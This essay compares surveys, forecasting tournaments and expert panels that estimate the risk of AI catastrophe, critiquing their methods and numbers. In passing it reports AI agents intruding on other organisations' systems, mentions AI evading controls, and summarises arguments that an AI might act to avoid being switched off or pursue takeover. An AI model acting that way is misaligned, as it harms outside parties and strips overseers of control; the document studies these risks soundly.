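O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They then assigned each of 3,718 answers by hand to up to three categories.

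Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Malicious use was the most common topic at 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to think of AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Answers about a researcher's greatest worry leave out the lesser ones, and "malicious use" could mean anything from fraud to a pandemic. The study is strong evidence that catastrophe is not most researchers' main worry, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential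 threat of AI?* accepts this limit and treats the answers as useful for showing current perceptions of risk, not for making predictions.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample than AI Impacts but a lower response rate. They invited 99,516 authors of papers posted to a large online archive, offered no payment, and used 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the questionnaire. About 5% finished it, compared with 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. The invitation list was also broader, including scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, which may have lowered the share of respondents who named existential risk.

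The study also suggests that researchers may be divided over whether artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. An expert model may therefore need a node for whether anyone builds such a system, so that people who doubt that anyone will can still use the rest of the diagram.

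### People inside the AI companies

Surveys that recruit through publications reach relatively few people at the companies that build the most advanced systems. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Company staff can see unreleased models, know how much of their employers' research AI already does, and can investigate accidents from the inside. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

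In July 2026 a group of these employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the resulting systems. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) explains that a central fear is this self-improvement combined with misalignment.

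The statement contains the mechanism that van Erven missed. In a diagram, one arrow would lead from automated research to faster progress, and another from faster progress to less time for finding and correcting wrong goals. Competition would make a voluntary slowdown less likely, but an international agreement could counteract that pressure. In 2023, researchers outside the companies gave some support to the first arrow. They were asked about the argument for a feedback loop in which AI makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and their median answer was an even chance that it was broadly correct.

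The number of signatures doesn't measure how common these fears are among company staff, because people chose whether to sign and nobody surveyed the colleagues who didn't. According to a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July 2026, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI.

Individual insiders have also given alarming estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes a similar figure, for the next ten years alone, to a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very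 near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. But Christiano is also among the people Clarke's respondents relied on for their predictions about AI timelines. A study that counts such people both as safety specialists and as company insiders will overstate the agreement between the two groups.

Insiders' financial interests could lead them to overstate or understate the risk. Talk of catastrophe may attract regulation and put off customers, but it also makes a company's products sound powerful. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that executives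 and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press, and that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt". Coxon no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect, but outsiders cannot check his account of private conversations.

Even a call to slow down can serve a company's interests if the slowdown also applies to its rivals. Anyone who interviews insiders should therefore record their employers and any shares they hold, recruit from several companies, and offer anonymity, which 267 signatories on the July list chose. Interviews should focus on what insiders have observed, such as how much research AI does unsupervised and how often it evades controls, because colleagues can confirm or dispute those reports.

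## Using superforecasters as the source

Superforecasters count as experts because they have repeatedly predicted events more accurately than other people, whereas safety specialists and machine-learning researchers count as experts because of the work they do. That qualification may appeal to a researcher who cannot decide between the other groups, because nobody becomes a superforecaster by holding a particular view of AI.

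### How forecasters earn the title

The term "superforecaster" comes from a four-year competition that a US intelligence research agency funded in the early 2010s. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to give probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost on a certain date. Each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and put them in teams together. If their accuracy had been only luck, their scores should have slipped back towards the average. Instead they became more accurate, which suggests at least some skill.

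The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0, so a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain it will happen. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one.

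*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a level playing field that reveals who gives more accurate probabilities on which topics. A professor and a retired engineer answer the same questions, and nobody has to assess their credentials. But a good record at forecasting elections and gold prices is a reason to trust someone about AI only if the skill carries over.

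### Whether forecasters beat experts

Superforecasters owe much of their fame to the claim that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, acknowledge that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The closest figure, 34.7%, comes from comparing a prediction market, in which analysts traded bets on 139 questions, with an algorithm that pooled forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers on the same questions.

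In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022), two members of the consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts. They report that part of the algorithm's advantage came from how it pooled forecasts, and that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets. The best study in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers suspected that expertise might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning, though they gave this only a 40% chance.

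Evidence on long-range forecasts is even scarcer. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. A communicator therefore has good reason to prefer superforecasters to the general public, but much less reason to prefer them to people who study the hazard.

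### The 2022 tournament

The main source of superforecasters' views on AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held from June to October 2022. Tetlock runs FRI with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses these counts, but this must be a mistake, because the accompanying table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

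Participants had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers spent about six months defining the outcomes, sometimes over several pages, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Karger describes the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters or experts and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own one last time.

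FRI offered money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that persuaded others. Participants wrote more than five million words and typically spent dozens of hours on the task, whereas the AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that relies on the tournament's pandemic forecasts, calls them the gold standard and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use something else. The effort and the careful definitions make the XPT better than a quick poll, but it is harder to say how much the payments improved the forecasts for 2100.

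### Paying people to predict one another

A tournament organiser can pay forecasters for accuracy on a question about 2024 once the year is over, but a prize for accuracy about 2100 would come too late for them to collect, and nobody could pay it if humanity were extinct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly. For its longer-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

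Suppose the experts' median forecast for some disaster is 4%. A participant who predicted a median of 5% missed by one percentage point, and a participant who predicted 10% missed by six. Squaring the errors gives penalties of 1 and 36. The organisers can award the prize once they have collected the forecasts, without waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

The hope is that people who expect others to reason well will look for the truth, since careful reasoners should arrive at it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) illustrates this with three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if two of them know that the third, Anna, always studies the question properly, they can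 match her only by studying it too.

Under this method, someone who knows an important fact that the others have missed scores better by ignoring it when predicting their forecasts. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that few useful facts stay private. That may not be enough for AI safety, where much of the relevant knowledge is unpublished or hard to explain to outsiders. XPT participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so they had no need to misreport their beliefs, but this also meant that nothing directly checked their own estimates for 2100.

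To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked about 1,300 people ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, and randomly assigned them to different rewards. One group could win money for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and another for matching the actual outcomes. On the main measure, the two groups were equally accurate and beat a third group whose prizes went to random winners. On a secondary measure, rewarding people for matching the outcomes worked slightly better. All ten questions had answers within four weeks, so the experiment is weak support for using the method on events 78 years away.

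### What the two groups predicted

| Outcome from AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | about 7 |
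| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | about 6 |

The median superforecaster and expert estimates of extinction by 2100 differ by 2.6 percentage points, or a factor of about eight. Individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. When the Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people from opposite sides for a debate, the two camps put existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 0.12%. A writer who says the two groups are orders of magnitude apart on extinction this century has confused the range of individual views with the difference between the groups.

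The median estimates for extinction from all causes were 6% among experts across all fields and 1% among superforecasters. In the interview, Karger recalled these figures as the estimates for extinction from AI.

The AI experts' 3% is also far below the 25% that safety specialists gave at the 2026 Summit, but the Summit question included permanent disempowerment, while the XPT question covered only deaths. A communicator whose diagram ends in loss of control therefore cannot take the probability of that outcome from the XPT.

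Superforecasters still considered the problem important despite their low estimates. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Reasons the teams gave

The written explanations are probably more useful than the probabilities for drawing an expert model. Hadshar's summary groups them around questions that could each become a node, such as whether very advanced AI arrives in time, whether it has a reason and the means to harm people, and whether people put it in charge of critical systems.

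Participants who gave high estimates named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means. They also argued that an AI might act first to avoid being switched off. The sceptics replied that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find them. They added that humans would fight back, regulators would step in, and other AI systems might improve security. Many of these points apply to extinction but not to smaller catastrophes, since an AI that could not reach a remote island might still kill a tenth of humanity. A diagram that included the sceptics' points would have arrows for factors that make the harm less likely, which a diagram drawn only by worried specialists might lack.

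The groups also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered.) The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed the same timing. The comparison is rough, because the new question did not define extinction or say that AI had to be the cause.

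Some of the remaining disagreement may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Perhaps they saw civilisation as more fragile. Superforecasters may have an advantage in judging how fragile it is, since whether humanity could survive a struggle with AI depends partly on how governments and armies behave, but they have less of an advantage in judging whether an AI system would start such a struggle.

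### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of paid argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. If both groups had been weighing the same evidence with open minds, they should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

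This is evidence that the most worried participants misjudged their colleagues, perhaps by assuming that others found the arguments equally convincing. It is weaker evidence that they misjudged AI, because someone can be right about a danger even if they misjudge how many people recognise it.

The same caution applies to another result that seems to favour the sceptics. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Superforecasters had better overall reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from earlier tournaments. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

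The pattern would also appear if every participant assumed that other people shared their own opinion. A participant who puts the probability of extinction at 1% would then come close to both group medians, while one who puts it at 25% would miss both badly. The first would earn a much better score without knowing anything more about AI.

Participants gave more ordinary explanations for the deadlock. One pointed out that discussions took place in comment threads, often with long delays, and wished for calls where people could examine one another's assumptions. Another suspected that starting superforecasters and experts in separate teams had made both sides stubborn. If they are right, a different format might have produced more agreement.

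### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The total counts different dates and versions of a question separately.) *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the superforecasters with the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

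The other AI results followed the same pattern. Both groups underestimated progress on three well-known tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models achieved, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the questions also covered climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have been readier to expect rapid change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.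 Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

FRI then checked whether the most accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so choosing the people who had done best on the 38 questions would not have favoured either the worried participants or the sceptics.

These findings undermine the argument from track record, which assumes that superforecasters are more accurate than the experts and that accuracy on short-run questions goes with a particular view of the long run. Neither held in this tournament. The findings do support a weaker claim, that superforecasters without specialist training kept up with specialists on a wide range of subjects. That is impressive, but it gives no reason to replace 3% with 0.38%.

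The check doesn't vindicate the experts either. Only a few of the resolved questions concerned AI, and predicting its progress is a different task from predicting its dangers. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because 38 questions are well short of the 100 or so needed to separate skill from luck. If the accuracy scores are mostly noise, they won't correlate with anything. The questions may also have missed what people disagree about. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI developments than about the risk.

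Better tests will come in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

Even a long record of accuracy would not show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. Most research on forecasting skill, Karger says in the interview, concerns questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Someone who is good at telling 60% from 70% may be bad at telling 0.3% from 3%. If a type of disaster has a 3% chance, it won't happen 97% of the time, and in those cases a forecaster who said 0.38% will look just as right as one who said 3%. Telling them apart would take dozens of comparable cases, and we can observe only one future.

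### Who took part and how hard they tried

Several criticisms of the XPT concern its experts, so they affect the comparison more than the superforecasters' figures. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quotes these numbers from the full report in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They cover experts in all fields, and attending a meetup does not commit anyone to a belief about AI. Still, the difference is large enough to raise the same concern about selection effects as surveys of safety specialists do. Some of the eightfold gap between the two groups may reflect differences between people inside and outside the movement.

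The drop-out rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and hence to predictions of disaster. Nobody measured the participants' personalities to check this, but FRI itself cautions that its experts were not representative of their fields. The sample of AI experts was also small. With 29 answers on extinction, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. That interval is wide because individuals disagreed so much, and it accounts only for chance, not for bias in who took part.

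The briefing may also have influenced participants' estimates. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, and one each of 10%, 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. This could have pulled the experts up towards 5% and raised the superforecasters' figures too. The list may also have restrained the most worried participants. One who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others saw 10% as the extreme position and did not want to go beyond it.

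An FRI employee expected the wording to affect participants less than it affects the public, whose answers change drastically with the question's format. That is plausible for superforecasters, who work with probabilities all the time, but the relevant experiment tested only the public.

Effort varied as well. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Others complained of hasty notes and of answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. A few careless answers hardly change the median of 88 people, though they matter more in a group of 30. The more serious worry is that people spread their attention over dozens of questions and never looked closely at AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought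 many colleagues had dismissed recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to examine it enough to see why he disagreed.

Their forecasts are also old. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters may well have changed their minds since, so a researcher who wants their current views should not rely on the XPT.

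### Skilled forecasters who are not sceptics

Some people with good forecasting records consider AI dangerous, so the XPT does not show that good forecasters generally consider it safe. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that chose most of its members for their strong results on public forecasting sites. Its three founders were once among the top four on one such site, ahead of every superforecaster there. In 2022, eleven members estimated the probability that AI with unintended goals would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

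This 25% is for takeover, so it is not directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. But even the group's lowest answer was well above what a reader of the XPT might expect from skilled forecasters.

Samotsvety has its own selection effect, because some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. To allow for this, it separately published the combined estimate of the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. That estimate was 14%, lower than the full group's but still substantial. Most members had also read at least part of the same report arguing that AI systems might seek power, and they discussed it together over several weeks. They may have understood the danger better than superforecasters who spent less time on it, or they may all have been influenced by one persuasive document.

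Misha Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety and co-wrote the Arb review that cast doubt on whether generalists beat experts. A researcher should not treat Samotsvety and the review as unrelated sources, though the connection does not make the review wrong.

A forecasting record therefore does not settle which probability belongs in the expert model. The XPT superforecasters gave a low figure and Samotsvety gave a high one, and researchers who chose either group could say that they relied on proven forecasters. To keep their own opinions out of the choice, researchers should decide what record qualifies a person, including how many questions they have answered and how many of those were about AI, before seeing anyone's estimate of the risk.

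## Using policy specialists and mixed panels as the source

Sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that regulators would step in before an AI system could kill everyone. Policy specialists study whether regulators would do so. They know who has the legal power to stop a dangerous project, how long such decisions take, and how companies respond to rules that restrict them. But surveys seldom report policy specialists' views separately, so most of the evidence comes from panels that mix them with computer scientists, economists and company staff.

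### What policy specialists can add to the diagram

Safety specialists usually describe a catastrophe as happening only if nobody stops the system in time. A policy specialist can divide stopping the system into several steps, such as whether a government restricts its release. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a mixed panel in spring 2026 when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

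Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. They also thought Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos showed that AI had become dangerous enough to justify a restriction. Those who expected a late restriction argued that such voluntary restraint replaces government action. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from a company's decision to withhold a model to legal restriction, even if it is unclear whether withholding the model makes a restriction more or less likely.

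On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. This distinction also matters for the diagram, because restricting a model before release can prevent harm that a later restriction can only limit.

Policy specialists also study how competition affects safety. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a developer who slows down to make a system safer bears the cost alone, while all of society benefits. Competition can also tempt developers to lobby for weaker regulation. Company precautions and government oversight may then fail together, although each was supposed to make up for the other's failures.

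Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance of a race between developers. In a race, each of two safeguards fails 60% of the time, independently of the other. Without a race, neither fails. Each safeguard then fails 30% of the time overall. Someone who treated the two as independent overall would multiply 30% by 30% and conclude that both fail 9% of the time. The true figure is 18%, because the safeguards fail only during races. A diagram with arrows from competition to both safeguards would prevent this mistake.

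Some of the judgements policy specialists offer are about duty, and these don't belong in an influence diagram. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate each actor's responsibility for each risk, using a definition that combined who should act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. The panel rated governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible. One panellist objected that regulators are no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes, a dispute that better evidence would not settle. Anyone interviewing policy specialists for an expert model should ask who could prevent the harm and what would happen if they did nothing, not who deserves the blame.

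### Why surveys rarely isolate them

Surveyors can find machine-learning researchers through their papers and superforecasters through their scores, but there is no comparable record for policy specialists. A civil servant who drafts AI rules may never have published anything, and a think-tank analyst may have been a programmer two years ago. Surveyors therefore tend to group policy specialists with other respondents, as Clarke and colleagues did in 2020 when they surveyed safety and governance researchers together.

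The category is also broad. FRI's panel includes people from Brookings and RAND, which study public policy of every kind, and from AI Now, which is best known for criticising the power of technology companies. It also includes people from GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which concentrate on advanced AI and whose staff could often be called AI safety specialists. One researcher might recruit ten people from these last two organisations, and another might recruit ten from AI Now. Both could say they had consulted policy specialists, but they would probably draw different diagrams.

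### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began monthly surveys in June 2025, is the largest regular source of policy specialists' forecasts. It started with 339 experts, of whom 119 worked in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

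In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and influential staff at NGOs. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing. Those explanations are valuable for drawing an expert model because they describe mechanisms as well as probabilities.

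The early surveys covered AI's abilities, its use in science and its spread through society. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. About 20 would have reached that level by chance if the professions had agreed completely, so a few of the differences may be real, but the surveys gave no sign that economists as a group were sceptics or that industry staff were enthusiasts.

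Individuals still disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues asked people for a range as well as a best guess, so they could separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation. An expert's profession would have been a poor predictor of which side they were on.

### Recruitment or discipline

If professions hardly differ, the gaps between earlier groups of experts may have come from how organisers recruited them. The Forecasting Research Institute's own studies give this some support. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, the median LEAP expert put it at 5%, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both studies defined catastrophe the same way, and the later experts gave the lower figure even though AI had advanced enormously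 since 2022.

However, many experts in the tournament had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP chose people for their prominence. LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists, and it takes up much less of its members' time than the tournament did. Any of these differences could have lowered the median.

The agreement between professions does not show that AI safety specialists think like everyone else. LEAP has no separate category for them, so they may be spread across computer science, industry and policy. Suppose a fifth of the people in each profession were safety specialists who put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and everyone else put it at 2%. Every profession would have a median of 2%, so comparing the medians would not reveal the disagreement. The early surveys were also mostly about progress, and people who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about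 how dangerous it will be.

So LEAP is fairly good evidence that training as an economist or a computer scientist does not determine someone's forecasts of AI progress. FRI could test how much recruitment affects risk estimates by comparing randomly selected members of one profession with members nominated by their colleagues.

### Wave 9 on catastrophe

Panellists in LEAP's ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, answered direct questions about catastrophe. They gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

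| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of AI progress changes the estimate for 2100 by a factor of five, so it should have its own node. Optimists and pessimists agreed that it matters because faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Policy specialists can help settle this better than programmers can, because the relevant evidence is how governments have responded to earlier disasters.

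Weighting the two scenarios by probability would be one way to combine them, but LEAP's launch survey does not directly supply the weights. The average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the question was about what LEAP panellists would say in 2030 about the progress made by then, so the figure is not a direct estimate of the probability of rapid progress. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out.

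There is some reason to pay more attention to the rapid column. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and superforecasters even less.

Panellists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic but give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe, so the diagram's final node needs a rule for classifying such cases.

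### Whether the gap with superforecasters persists

Wave 9 also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Here the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, with a median of 70% compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Both expert groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

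The crash of one airliner could kill 50 people, so these high figures are compatible with a 5% chance of catastrophe. They also suggest that superforecasters do not generally dismiss danger from AI. Perhaps they expect accidents but think society will contain them. Both groups gave a median probability of 50% that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030.

It is harder to tell whether the groups still differ about global catastrophe. In 2022, the superforecasters' estimate of its probability by 2100 was about a sixth of the AI experts'. FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for experts and doesn't separate them by profession. The forecasts for the smaller event show that the groups don't differ on every question, but someone choosing between them should not assume that the gap has closed for catastrophe.

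### The MIT-led Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, published their study in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three.

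The panel considered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would introduce new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures.

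Participants came from 37 countries. Only 12 worked in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI, but 155 said they had expertise in governance failure. The study identifies policy specialists mainly by their own description. Participants could also nominate themselves through a public form, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people who were unusually concerned about AI.

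People rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in a final question about their top concerns. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Limiting the ratings this way kept privacy experts from guessing about bioweapons, but it also meant that each estimate came from people who had chosen to work on that danger, perhaps because it worried them. The study's ranking of risks therefore partly reflects who rated each one.

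### A much lower threshold

The Delphi study's main finding was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards. LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by the same year, and most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. The Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had a comparable effect on society, such as permanent authoritarian rule. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, which is about 800 times as many people, and financial losses alone cannot meet it.

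Some panellists noticed how easily losses could reach the financial threshold, and gave examples that don't require any deaths. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where people were generally flourishing. Another wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years.

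Press coverage can lose this detail. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the results as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". A reader would reasonably take that as a forecast of deaths, but panellists could have been thinking of financial losses or the collapse of democracy. Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together, because the same disaster could involve several of the risks.

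### How a broad panel changes the content

| Risk in the Delphi study | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

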